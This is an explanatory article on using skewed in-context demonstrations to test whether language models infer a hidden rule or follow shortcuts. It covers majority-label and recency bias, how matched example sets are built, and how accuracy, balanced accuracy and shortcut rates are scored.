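# Biased In-Context Examples as a Test of Whether Language Models Infer the Rule

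## Learning a rule from examples in the prompt

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and computes which words are likely to come next. When the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, the most likely continuation is often the solution. *In-context learning* happens when a model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). Each solved example, an input together with its answer, is a *demonstration*, and the unsolved case at the end is the *query*.

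A prompt with demonstrations usually doesn't fully state the rule that generates their answers, which is called the *hidden rule*. A model may answer the query by inferring that rule, or by following some other pattern that the few demonstrations happen to share. When the demonstrations are representative, both methods tend to give the same answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence for either. Researchers can distinguish the two by choosing demonstrations that are all correct but unrepresentative, then posing a query on which the rule and the pattern give different answers.

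### Examples in place of training

The term in-context learning spread with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) contrasted in-context learning with fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on one task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 used far fewer examples. A "few-shot" prompt usually held 10 to 100 demonstrations, which was as many as the model could read at once. A "one-shot" prompt had one demonstration and a description of the task, and a "zero-shot" prompt had only the description.

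According to Brown and colleagues, one advantage of few-shot prompting is that a model is less likely to fit an overly narrow set of cases than when it is fine-tuned on a large but narrow dataset. But ten examples can also be narrow, and the person who wrote them may not notice. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

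That question is still open. De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. But in a large set of experiments, models deduced patterns from regularities in the prompt, which left them sensitive to how the data were distributed. This sensitivity was marked when models used chain of thought, writing out their reasoning before the answer.

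When the rule is a random linear function, the right response to a limited sample is known exactly. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small model from scratch on prompts built from such functions. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and the answer was a weighted sum of them, with hidden weights that changed from prompt to prompt. Twenty examples are enough to determine the function. With fewer, infinitely many functions fit, and the best guess uses only the part of the function that the examples determine. The model's predictions closely followed that best guess. Its scaled error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

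So a network of this type can learn to handle an incomplete sample about as well as anyone could. But that model had trained only on linear functions, which in effect limited the candidates it had to consider. A general language model has trained on text of every sort, so it has no such restriction when it reads six numbers marked yes or no.

### Rule, shortcut and diagnostic query

Let r be the hidden rule, a function that gives the correct answer r(x) for every input x. The prompt contains k demonstrations, (x₁, r(x₁)) to (xₖ, r(xₖ)). A *shortcut* is a different function s, usually simpler, for which s(xᵢ) = r(xᵢ) in every demonstration. A model therefore cannot distinguish r from s using the demonstrations alone. A query x is *diagnostic* if s(x) ≠ r(x). The model's answer to a diagnostic query matches the rule, the shortcut, or neither.

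A prompt can illustrate the rule "yes if the number is a multiple of 3" without stating it, by showing 12, 18 and 30 with the answer yes, and 7, 10 and 25 with the answer no. All six answers are correct, but "multiple of 6" fits them just as well, because every yes example is even. For the query 15, the rule gives yes and this shortcut gives no. If the prompt also shows 9 with the answer yes, the shortcut no longer fits the examples, since 9 is not a multiple of 6.

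Even this small example takes some care to build. It includes 10 to rule out a cruder shortcut, "even number", which would otherwise fit. The three no cases, 7, 10 and 25, also happen to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the pattern "yes unless the remainder is 1" fits all six demonstrations and still fits after 9 is added. A number with remainder 2, such as 14, is needed to tell this pattern apart from the intended rule.

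| Number | Use | Multiple of 3 (the rule) | Multiple of 6 | Yes unless remainder is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 18, 30 | demonstrations | yes | yes | yes |
| 7, 10, 25 | demonstrations | no | no | no |
| 15 | query | yes | no | yes |
| 9 | extra demonstration | yes | no | yes |
| 14 | second query | no | no | yes |

A correct answer to 15 is thus evidence against "multiple of 6", but it does not rule out other patterns or even show that the model used the number. Only odd multiples of 3 distinguish "multiple of 3" from "multiple of 6", and the correct answer to all of them is yes, so a model that always says yes would get every one right. A fair score must therefore include ordinary queries as well as diagnostic ones.

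When a task allows only yes or no, and the rule and the shortcut give different answers, any response that doesn't match the rule matches the shortcut. A model that guesses at random will therefore appear to follow the shortcut half the time. In tasks with more possible answers, an error can match neither the rule nor the shortcut.

### Two kinds of skew

The set with 12, 18 and 30 has three answers of each kind, but its inputs are skewed because even numbers are paired with yes more often than the rule requires. A set can also be skewed in how often each answer appears. Suppose the prompt shows 9, 12, 18, 21 and 30 as yes and only 10 as no, and the query is 7. The odd numbers 9 and 21 rule out the multiple-of-6 shortcut, but five of the six answers are yes, so a model that drifts towards the most common answer will get 7 wrong. This drift is called *majority-label bias*.

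The two kinds of skew differ in whether the unintended rule fits all the demonstrations. "Multiple of 6" fits every demonstration in the first set, so a model that adopts it is consistent with the evidence. In the second set, 10 contradicts "always yes", which gives someone who reads the prompt as a puzzle about rules a reason to reject that answer. A model that gives it anyway is following the most frequent answer despite a counterexample. "Always yes" is a shortcut in the strict sense only when every demonstration has the answer yes.

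The survey *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) lists shortcut learning and label bias as the two main biases that demonstration data can carry. Models have picked up on single letters and symbols, common and rare words, whole sentences, the length and style of a text, and the concepts in it, as when every text about food has the same label. Another survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes "acquired" shortcuts, which a model takes from the demonstrations, from "instinctive" ones, which it brings from training, such as a preference for one answer word whatever the prompt contains. It identifies skewed demonstrations as the main source of acquired shortcuts. A model with an instinctive preference for "no" would fail on 15 under any set of examples, so experimenters need a balanced set to compare with the skewed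 one.

Both kinds of skew appear in word problems from a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entries. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, is a case of a misleading feature. Each of its ten demonstrations describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. The correct answer depends on the expected value, the sum of the possible gains and losses weighted by their probabilities. In all ten, the person won when the expected value was positive and lost when it was negative, so judging the bet by its outcome gives the same answers as the real rule. In the query, David took a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6 percent chance of winning 5, and he won. The expected value is a loss of 46.70 dollars, so he was wrong to take the bet even though he won.

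Another entry, Repetitive Algebra, over-represents one answer. The prompt gives nine simple equations in a row with the solution 39, a tenth with the solution 35, and then the query, whose correct solution is again 39. A model that copies the most frequent answer therefore gets the query right without doing any algebra, so the query can't show whether the skew toward 39 misleads the model. The task can only detect the error of copying the most recent answer.

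For both tasks, crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every case in a random sample of at least fifty. This is some evidence that the intended rule was not chosen arbitrarily from the rules that fit the examples.

### Wrong labels are a different test

Some of the best-known experiments on demonstrations change the answers. In the running example, this would mean showing 12 with the answer no. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts of 16 demonstrations with random ones. They tested 26 datasets and six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and ran each model in two ways. Performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Min and colleagues concluded that the models got little from the pairing of inputs with answers,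 and more from seeing the possible labels, the sort of text to expect and the format of the reply.

Skewed pairings could still mislead such models. The datasets covered familiar tasks such as judging sentiment, where a model that recognises the task can supply the right mapping from its training. But a model can't recognise the rule "multiple of 3" from the labels yes and no alone. It has to infer the rule from the pairings, so a misleading pattern in them could lead it to the wrong one.

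The finding also did not hold for larger models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports experiments that systematically flipped the labels in the demonstrations and scored models against the normal labels, so a model that fully followed the demonstrations would score 0 percent. GPT-3 models fell only to chance accuracy, but the ability to go below chance emerged with scale. More recent work uses rules that a model cannot simply recall. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to infer an arithmetic operator from demonstrations, one of which the researchers had corrupted.

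All these experiments measure how a model resolves a conflict, either between the prompt and what it learned earlier or between one demonstration and the rest. A skewed set of examples contains no such conflict, since every answer in it is true. A model can rely on every answer and still get the query wrong, and being better at spotting bad data would not help.

### Specifying a task by example

Developers routinely use examples to show language models what they want. The companies that sell the models encourage this but also warn about the risk. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for its current Claude models, recommends examples that cover edge cases and vary enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends always putting clear instructions next to the examples, because without them models "might pick up on unintended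 patterns or relationships".

Varied examples reduce the ambiguity but cannot remove it. If the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 30, six demonstrations leave 24 answers open, so 2²⁴ yes/no rules, nearly 17 million, fit the prompt perfectly. A seventh demonstration halves that number. Almost all of these rules are absurd and would never occur to a person, so something other than the examples is ruling them out. Which of the remaining rules a reasoner should prefer is a separate question.

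McKenzie and colleagues make a practical version of this point, that no prompt can demonstrate the intended behaviour in every situation. They connect it with goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently carries out a task that fits its examples but is not the one its users meant. The system's competence makes the mistake hard to notice. A model that applies the rule "multiple of 6" will answer five queries in six correctly if the numbers are random, and its errors will all fall on one type of case.

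Adding demonstrations helps only if they distinguish between the candidate rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a clear example. The task is to combine two numbers by addition, subtraction or multiplication, in arithmetic that wraps around at 17. The demonstration (0, 0) → 0 fits all three operations, so sixty-four copies of it carry no more information about the operation than one. Of the 289 possible input pairs, 242 give a different result for each operation, and one error-free demonstration using any of those pairs is enough to identify the operation.

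They found a similar contrast with full-size language models. In one test, the prompt paired countries with sports, and the model had to name the sport for a new country. An ambiguous pool of ten demonstrations fit several plausible rules, while an identifying pool of ten pointed much more strongly to one rule. With the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, accuracy on the identifying pool rose from 0.421 with two demonstrations to 0.602 with eight. On the ambiguous pool, it fell from 0.265 to 0.202.

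A second task, which paired companies with people such as their founders, gave less clear results. The identifying pool again did better at every size, but with the same model its accuracy fell from 0.940 to 0.845 as demonstrations were added, and its lead narrowed slightly. The two pools also contained different pairs, so they may have differed in more than ambiguity. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. A wrong sport could come from a rival rule that the ambiguous examples allowed or from missing knowledge about the country. To tell which, an experimenter would have to work out the rival rule's answer in advance and check for it.

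## How balanced, skewed, easy and hard example sets are built

The choice of hidden rule and shortcut determines what the demonstrations must have in common and which queries can tell the two apart.

### Choosing the rule and the shortcut

A good hidden rule is one the model cannot guess without demonstrations but can apply once given the rule. Experimenters can check both conditions in advance.

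The first check is to pose the queries without any examples. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, models scored close to chance on every task this way and much better with a few examples, which shows that they were using the examples. A sentiment task would fail this check because models can judge sentiment without examples.

For the second, they state the rule outright. Without this condition, a low score on examples could mean only that a model is bad at the arithmetic. *MatheMagic* (2025) reports both conditions for mathematics problems under an altered rule. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 71.4 percent correctly with the rule and no examples, but only 47.3 percent with 512 examples and no rule, so it was much better at applying the rule than at inferring it. GPT-5 did slightly better with the 512 examples (87.7 percent) than with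 the rule (83.7 percent).

The shortcut should be a feature that experimenters can add or remove without changing the right answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) includes a test with demonstrations whose questions end with the word "squares", which is paired with one answer letter. The word has no bearing on the questions, so deleting it doesn't change their answers. Inherent properties of the input are harder to handle. For example, 12 is always even, so an experimenter who wants to break the link between "even" and "yes" has to use a different number.

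Designers also have to decide how much the demonstrations should reveal. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a suite of text games, the demonstrations cover every combination a player needs in order to recover the rule. That is a sensible requirement for a balanced set, but a skewed set with a perfect shortcut can't meet it, because it leaves out the cases that would expose the shortcut.

### Building a skewed set and its match

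If the rule is "multiple of 3" and the shortcut is "multiple of 6", as before, a skewed set might show 12, 18 and 30 as yes and 10, 14 and 25 as no. Replacing 30 with 27 produces the matching balanced set. Two of the three numbers for each answer are now even, so evenness no longer predicts the answer. Both sets have six demonstrations, three of each answer, and every number has two digits. If a model outputs no for 15 after the first set and yes after the second, the number of examples, the frequency of yes and the length of the prompt cannot be the reason.

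The new demonstration, 27, and the query are both odd multiples of 3, so a model that copies the answer of the most similar example would also improve after the swap, without inferring the rule. This problem arises with any strict shortcut, because a demonstration that contradicts the shortcut is by definition the same type of case as a diagnostic query. Experimenters can reduce it by choosing a counterexample that differs from the queries in other ways, such as size.

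The natural way to vary the skew in the answers is to use three sets of examples: five yes and one no, three of each, and one yes and five no. With only the first set, a model that mostly answers yes could be following the examples or could already favor yes. The reversed set separates these causes, because a model that answers yes more often with the first set and less often with the last is following the examples, while one that answers yes equally often with all three already had that preference.

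*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The researchers used the five example questions for each of two computer science subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. They moved the correct answer in every example to option A, then did the same for B, C and D. For comparison, they also shuffled the options at random three times. They updated the answer letters to match the new positions, so every example remained correct.

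A random sample of examples can be skewed, so it can't replace a balanced set. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) describes a test in which a model predicted how people in a travel survey got around. The model answered "option 2" 82.38 percent of the time when every example had that answer, 57.76 percent when none did, and 80.01 percent when the examples were selected randomly. The random set probably had nearly the same effect as the all-option-2 set because option 2 was common in the survey and so also in the sample. Comparing only those two sets would have suggested that the mix of examples hardly mattered.

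*StrategyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can extract strategies from examples, uses "balanced" to mean that no task contributes far more examples than another. Within a task, some answers can still be much more common than others.

### Choosing the queries

The test needs ordinary queries such as 24 and 11, on which the shortcut "multiple of 6" gives the right answer, as well as diagnostic ones such as 15 and 21. A model that gets all four wrong has probably learned neither rule, while one that gets only 15 and 21 wrong has given the same answers the shortcut would give.

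Some researchers keep only the diagnostic queries. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark of honesty and consistency, includes a test with demonstrations whose answer is always A. The test excludes every question whose correct answer is A, which leaves 1,928 questions from 13 reasoning tasks, so any answer of A is an error. It also uses the same questions after ordinary demonstrations, so differences in the questions cannot explain a drop in accuracy. However, a model that avoids A for some other reason has a slight advantage, because with four options it guesses correctly one time in three instead of one in four.

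During early trials for *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests the analysis of physics data, models sometimes copied an answer from the examples instead of working out their own. The researchers then made sure that no query had the same answer as an earlier example, so copying could not earn a point. The Repetitive Algebra task doesn't take this precaution, and it is impossible in yes/no tasks because both answers have already appeared in the prompt.

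### Holding the rest of the prompt fixed

Small details of the setup can matter more than the skew. In *StaICC*, Cho and Inoue (2025) compared results from five papers that tested an older model, GPT2-XL, on sorting the same set of news articles by topic. The reported accuracies ranged from 31.7 to 65.6 percent. When Cho and Inoue varied the parts of the prompt, the connecting text, such as "Label:" before an answer, had the largest effect. The choice of answer words also had a strong effect, while the order of the demonstrations and the split of the data had minor ones. Their toolkit therefore fixes the layout, the sample and the order for every query. In a test of skew, this prevents a difference in layout from being mistaken for an effect of the examples.

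Holding everything fixed makes a result repeatable, but the result may still depend on one odd example. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested three models with five sets of eight demonstrations per task and found that the models' bias towards particular answers varied widely from set to set. Researchers can address this by drawing several skewed sets, building a balanced match for each and comparing within the pairs. The sets must differ only in the intended way. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) used five separate example sets, but one differed from the others in both its balance of verdicts and its mix of question types, so the researchers needed further controls to separate their effects.

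Order needs the same treatment, because a model may give extra weight to the last example it reads. An experimenter can shuffle the order or try the critical demonstration in every position. In the study of conflicting demonstrations, researchers placed the corrupted example in each of four positions, with three random draws per position and 60 queries, for 720 comparisons per task. The same procedure would work for a swapped example such as 27.

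A model can favor certain answers before it reads any examples, and this needs a separate check. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports results for Meta's LLaMA-65B on MMLU questions rearranged so that each letter was correct equally often. With no demonstrations, the model was right on 71.58 percent of questions whose answer was A but only 52.28 percent of those whose answer was D. With five demonstrations, its accuracy on A fell to 54.74 percent, and it was most accurate on B, at 70.76 percent. Without the first result, a reader might attribute the model's weakness on D to the examples, even though it was already present without them.

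*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) combines random ordering with calibration, a method that estimates how strongly a model favours each label and corrects its scores. Calibration suits a study of misleading features, where a general bias towards one label is a nuisance, but in a study of majority-label bias it could remove the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

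### The same design with images

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, automated the construction of example sets for image classifiers that learn new classes of object from a few labelled images. Those images play the same role as demonstrations, although the classifiers don't read prompts. Their framework, FewSTAB, first runs a captioning model on every available image and extracts the nouns and adjectives from the captions as attributes. For each test, it then picks five classes and pairs each with an attribute that only some of that class's images have.

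Suppose FewSTAB assigns "blue" to vases and "green" to bowls. Every labelled vase is blue, every labelled bowl is green, and neither class shows the other's colour. The vases in the test images are not blue, and where possible they are green, so a classifier that learned the colours will call them bowls. FewSTAB also gives priority to test images with few other common attributes, because a classifier might otherwise succeed by using a third feature, such as a table in the background.

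The control is a set of tasks drawn at random from the same collection. Zheng and colleagues scored each classifier by its accuracy on the worst of the five classes, averaged over 3,000 tasks. All ten methods did worse on the biased tasks. For example, with five labelled images per class from the miniImageNet collection, one of the better methods scored 55.66 percent on the random tasks and 36.85 percent on the biased ones.

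Most of this effect depended on the choice of test images. The average drop was 5.13 percentage points when the test images only lacked their own class's attribute, 13.30 points when they also carried another class's attribute, and 15.05 points with the final filter. The random tasks differ from the biased ones in both the labelled images and the test images, so a green vase might be hard to recognise whatever the classifier had seen before. Isolating the effect of the biased examples would require showing the same green vases after an unbiased set, as *BeHonest* does with its questions.

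Errors by the captioning model had little effect on how the ten methods ranked. Two captioning models often disagreed about what was in an image, but the rankings were almost the same whichever one was used, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used balanced sampling for a different purpose in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They tested whether demonstrations help language models that also accept images when a picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. One picture shows a peacock with three legs. A model that answers "two" is following a shortcut from training rather than from the demonstrations. They balanced the demonstrations because, if most had the answer "three", the model could get the peacock right by repeating the most common answer without looking at the legs.

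To prevent this, Wang and colleagues made each answer equally frequent in the demonstrations wherever possible. In the main setting, they also balanced ordinary pictures with edited ones that break the usual pattern. They prepared ten prompts for each combination of task, setting and number of demonstrations, and used the same ten for every query so that no query had better examples than another. With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 percentage points on edited pictures and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had mainly taught the answer format, the two gains should have been similar.

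Small example sets cannot always be balanced. The task on the direction an object faces has six possible answers, so a prompt with one, two or four demonstrations must leave some out. The variation between the ten prompts also comes partly from random sampling, because the researchers took only one sampled answer for each query and prompt.

### What "easy" and "hard" mean

Researchers use "easy" and "hard" for quite different properties, and a query can be easy in one sense and hard in another.

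In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) called an example easy if a surface pattern in it agreed with the right answer, and hard if the pattern disagreed. Their task was natural language inference, in which a system decides whether a premise entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit a given label, and their word choices left clues to that label. In the training data, 85.2 percent of hypotheses that mentioned "video games" were contradictions.

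Liu and colleagues collected such clues systematically. For a short word pattern b and a label l, they computed

p(l | b) = count(b, l) / count(b),

which is the share of training items containing b that have the label l. In SNLI, one of their two datasets, a pattern counted as a clue if it appeared in at least 50 items and this share was above 0.8. A test item was easy if all its clues pointed to the right label and hard if all of them pointed to a wrong one. They left out items with mixed clues. One hard item describes a man fitting his head into a toilet seat, and its hypothesis begins "A gentleman with no chest hair". The word "no" usually signals a contradiction, but the correct label is entailment.

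Hard items in this sense are diagnostic queries, and easy items are queries on which the shortcut helps. The systems tested were classifiers trained on the whole dataset, not models reading a prompt. InferSent, an older system, scored 97.2 percent on easy items and 58.9 percent on hard ones. RoBERTa, a stronger system, scored 98.9 percent on easy items and 75.8 percent on hard ones.

The researchers also tried the equivalent of a balanced set by removing training items that contained clues. As a control, they removed the same number of items at random while keeping the same mix of labels. With the strictest filter, which left 4 percent of the data, InferSent's gap between easy and hard items was 8.6 percentage points, compared with 45.1 for the control. Accuracy on hard items was 56.0 percent, only 7.3 points higher than in the control, while accuracy on easy items was 64.6 percent, 29.2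 points lower. The gap shrank mainly because the system lost the help of the clues, so a small gap is poor evidence that a system has learned the rule.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, classified queries as easy or hard by how well code-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3, answered them. They prompted the model with one example at a time from each dataset's standard set of worked examples, usually eight. A query was easy if at least six of the eight led the model to the right answer, and hard if at most one did. When the examples included written reasoning, 40.0 percent of the queries in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were easy and 28.3 percent were hard. In MultiArith, a simpler set, 94.3 percent were easy and none were hard.

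Whether a query is labeled easy or hard depends on the model and the group of examples as well as the query itself. Many hard queries would be easy for a stronger model, even with the same text. The labels also don't show whether the model used a shortcut.

Selecting queries by their results also makes changes in accuracy hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that adding more helpful demonstrations to a single helpful one reduced accuracy on easy queries, and that adding more unhelpful ones improved it on hard queries. They attributed this to interference and useful combinations among the examples. But they had chosen the first demonstration by whether it led to a right or wrong answer, so accuracy started near 100 percent or near zero, and almost any change to the prompt would have moved it towards the middle. The finding is compatible with interference but doesn't establish it.

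*LogiCity* (2024) simulates a city whose traffic obeys logical rules. A typical rule requires a novice driver near a pedestrian to slow down, unless another rule requires a stop. One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict what each road user will do. In its easy mode, the rules govern only "Slow" and "Stop", and everything else is "Normal". The hard mode keeps those rules and adds others, including some for "Fast", which is correct in only 715 of 14,240 cases (5 percent). Because the hard mode changes both the complexity of the rules and the frequency of the answers, either could cause a lower score.

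Other benchmarks vary the form of the rule but keep the type of task the same. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares rules about an object's own properties, such as "blue or round", with rules that also relate it to other objects. When prompted to state its rule, GPT-4 reached an accuracy near the end of the examples of 0.934 on the first type and 0.687 on the second. Wang and colleagues instead varied whether a typical answer could mislead the model. Their "simple" setting uses abstract figures that have no typical answer, and their "complex" setting uses recognisable objects.

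Some "hard" sets are simply collections of difficult items. *DeonticBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about legal and other rules, filtered the items automatically and then had people validate them. Designers' difficulty labels may not match how models perform. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 90.6 percent on questions about Indian financial regulation labeled hard and 79.4 percent on those labeled easy.

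Because skew and difficulty are separate, a complete experiment would test an easy rule and a hard rule, each with a balanced and a skewed example set. It would keep answer frequencies equal across the two rules to avoid the confusion in LogiCity. *BeHonest* provides ordinary and biased demonstrations for the same questions but has no easy and hard modes. Wang and colleagues use graded difficulty settings but always keep their demonstrations balanced.

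### Scoring the answers

Accuracy, the share of queries answered correctly, can be misleading when one answer is more common among the queries. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 80 queries and no for 20. A model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 80 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each answer class. This model gets 100 percent on the yes queries and 0 percent on the no queries, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent.

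Many studies of in-context learning report macro-F1. For each answer, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the cases with that answer it finds). Macro-F1 is the average over the answers. LogiCity uses its own weighted accuracy. If Rₐ is the recall for action a and Nₐ is the number of cases in which a is correct, the formula is

weighted accuracy = Σₐ (Rₐ / Nₐ) / Σₐ (1 / Nₐ).

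Dividing by Nₐ gives rare answers more weight. The table applies all four scores to the 100 queries.

| Model's behaviour | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | LogiCity's weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 80% | 50% | 44.4% | 20% |
| Always no | 20% | 50% | 16.7% | 80% |
| Right on 76 of 80 yes and 10 of 20 no | 86% | 72.5% | 75.2% | 59% |

Weighted accuracy gives a low score to a model that always gives the common answer, but a high score to one that always gives the rare answer. In the table, "always no" scores higher than a model that has clearly learned something. In LogiCity's hard mode, a program that always predicted "Fast" would be right in 5 percent of cases but have a weighted accuracy of about 65 percent, while the highest-scoring trained system in the benchmark's results got 54 percent. The program's balanced accuracy would be 25 percent, the chance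 level for four answers.

None of these scores shows why a model made an error. The shortcut rate, the share of diagnostic queries on which the model gives the shortcut's answer, is meant to show this. Suppose a model answers the same 40 diagnostic yes/no queries after a balanced set and again after a skewed one. It gives the shortcut's answer to 10 of them after the balanced set and 26 after the skewed set, so its shortcut rate rises from 25 to 65 percent. The difference of 40 percentage points estimates the effect of the skew. The 65 percent alone would overstate the effect, because random guessing produces a rate of 50 percent.

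When a task has more than two possible answers, errors that the shortcut doesn't explain need a separate count. If a model gets 18 of the 40 queries right, gives the shortcut's answer to 16 and something else to 6, its accuracy is 45 percent, its shortcut rate is 40 percent and its rate of other errors is 15 percent.

Researchers can also count the individual answers that change between matched prompts, as *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* does. In the yes/no example, the increase of 16 could consist of 18 answers that moved towards the shortcut and 2 that moved away. Some answers change by chance when a model samples its words at random, so running the same prompt twice gives a baseline.

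### Language models in LogiCity

LogiCity includes a small test of language models, which read descriptions of the scenes instead of images. The test uses 117 selected hard-mode questions about novice and reckless drivers, and each model received five randomly chosen demonstrations. GPT-4o answered 59.0 percent correctly and the older GPT-4 39.6 percent. People scored 81.2 percent, but they had read more training examples than the models.

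The published accuracies for each action imply that "Slow" was correct for 20 questions, "Normal" for 42, "Fast" for 25 and "Stop" for 30. These counts are enough to calculate balanced accuracies and add a baseline that always gives the same answer.

| | Slow | Normal | Fast | Stop | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.0% | 92.9% | 48.0% | 83.3% | 81.2% | 79.8% |
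| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 32.2% | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 57.9% | 25.3% | 2.2% | 39.6% | 40.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 82.5% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 2.4% | 86.7% | 40.0% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| Always "Normal" | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 25.0% |

GPT-4 was less than four points more accurate than a program that always outputs "Normal", and GPT-3.5 was less accurate than that program. The ranking also depends on the score used, since GPT-3.5 has higher accuracy than GPT-4o mini but lower balanced accuracy. People had trouble too, inferring rules for "Stop" that were too broad, which lowered their accuracy on "Fast".

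LogiCity reports that GPT-4 leaned strongly towards "Slow", the cautious choice. Majority-label bias is one possible cause. The demonstrations covered all four actions, so in any set of five, one action appears twice. If that action was "Slow", GPT-4 may have been following the examples. The lean could equally come from training. GPT-4o, for instance, tended to rely on common sense, such as the idea that reckless drivers always go fast. LogiCity did not vary the balance of the demonstrations, so its result does not show the cause. Posing the same 117 questions four times, with a different action repeated in the demonstrations each time, would show whether the lean changes with the repeated action.

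## When one answer is over-represented in the examples

### A shift in the starting odds

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reported the first systematic measurements of majority-label bias, using GPT-3. The researchers gave four sentences from film reviews, each labeled Positive or Negative, to a version of the model with 2.7 billion weights. They then asked it to label new sentences from a set with equal numbers of both. When one label was more common among the four examples, the model gave that label far too often. A single example could have a similar effect. On a task with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0 percent with no examples to 25.9 percent with one, and the researchers traced such drops to the model repeating the one answer in the prompt.

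The bias also appeared when the model could answer with any word. In a factual recall test with four examples in the prompt, 50.2 percent of the model's answers repeated one of the example answers, although one of these was correct for only 24.7 percent of the questions.

Zhao and colleagues found that biases of this kind usually amount to a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. With one set of review examples, the model gave Positive a high probability for almost everything, so the usual cut-off of 50 percent produced many false positives. Moving the cut-off to 68 percent raised accuracy to 94 percent, which shows that the model could tell good reviews from bad ones despite its bias towards Positive.

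For a yes/no task, a simplified formula expresses this idea:

log [P(yes | x, C) / P(no | x, C)] = e(x) + b(C).

The left side is the log-odds of yes, which is positive when the model favours yes and negative when it favours no. On the right, e(x) is the evidence from the query x, and b(C) depends on the demonstrations C but is the same for every query. Majority-label bias is a change in b(C). It acts like a change in the model's *prior*, the probability it gives each answer before taking the query into account. Real demonstrations also give the model information about the task, so they change e(x) as well.

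Suppose that after a balanced set of examples for the rule "multiple of 3", a model gives yes a probability of 30 percent for 7 and 5 percent for 11, and that a skewed set multiplies the odds of yes by five. For 7, the odds go from 3:7 to 15:7, a probability of 68 percent, so the answer changes to a wrong yes. For 11, they go from 1:19 to 5:19, or 21 percent, so the answer is still no. The same shift can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on a task that is hard for the model without affecting it on an easy one.

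### Frequent answers and recent answers

A model may also favour an answer because it appears near the end of the prompt, even when the examples contain each answer equally often. This is called *recency bias*. After two Positive reviews followed by two Negative ones, GPT-3 strongly favoured Negative. Recency could even outweigh frequency. After three Positive reviews and a final Negative one, the model answered Negative nearly 90 percent of the time. In the factual recall test, it overused the answers of the first two examples by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those of the last two by 14.3 and 16.1 points.

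An experiment that changes only the number of yes examples may therefore also change which answer comes last. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) deals with this by randomising the order. The researchers started from balanced prompts with the labels "foo" and "bar" and used queries whose correct answer was always "foo". Removing one "foo" example lowered accuracy in nearly every test, and removing one "bar" example raised it. The loss of information from removing an example should have lowered accuracy in both cases, so the rise suggests that the balance of labels affected the answers. The researchers link the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier parts of the text, and propose separate corrections for majority-label bias and recency bias.

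In Repetitive Algebra, nine examples have the solution 39 and the last has 35, so the two biases favor different answers. The model must choose between these numbers for the query −11 = c + −50. The solution is 39, so a right answer doesn't show whether the model copied or calculated. Changing the query to −9 = c + −50 and letting the model answer freely would distinguish the two, because the solution would be 41, which none of the examples have.

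| How the model answers | Original query (solution 39) | Changed query (solution 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the most frequent answer | 39, right | 39, wrong |
| Copies the most recent answer | 35, wrong | 35, wrong |
| Solves the equation | 39, right | 41, right |

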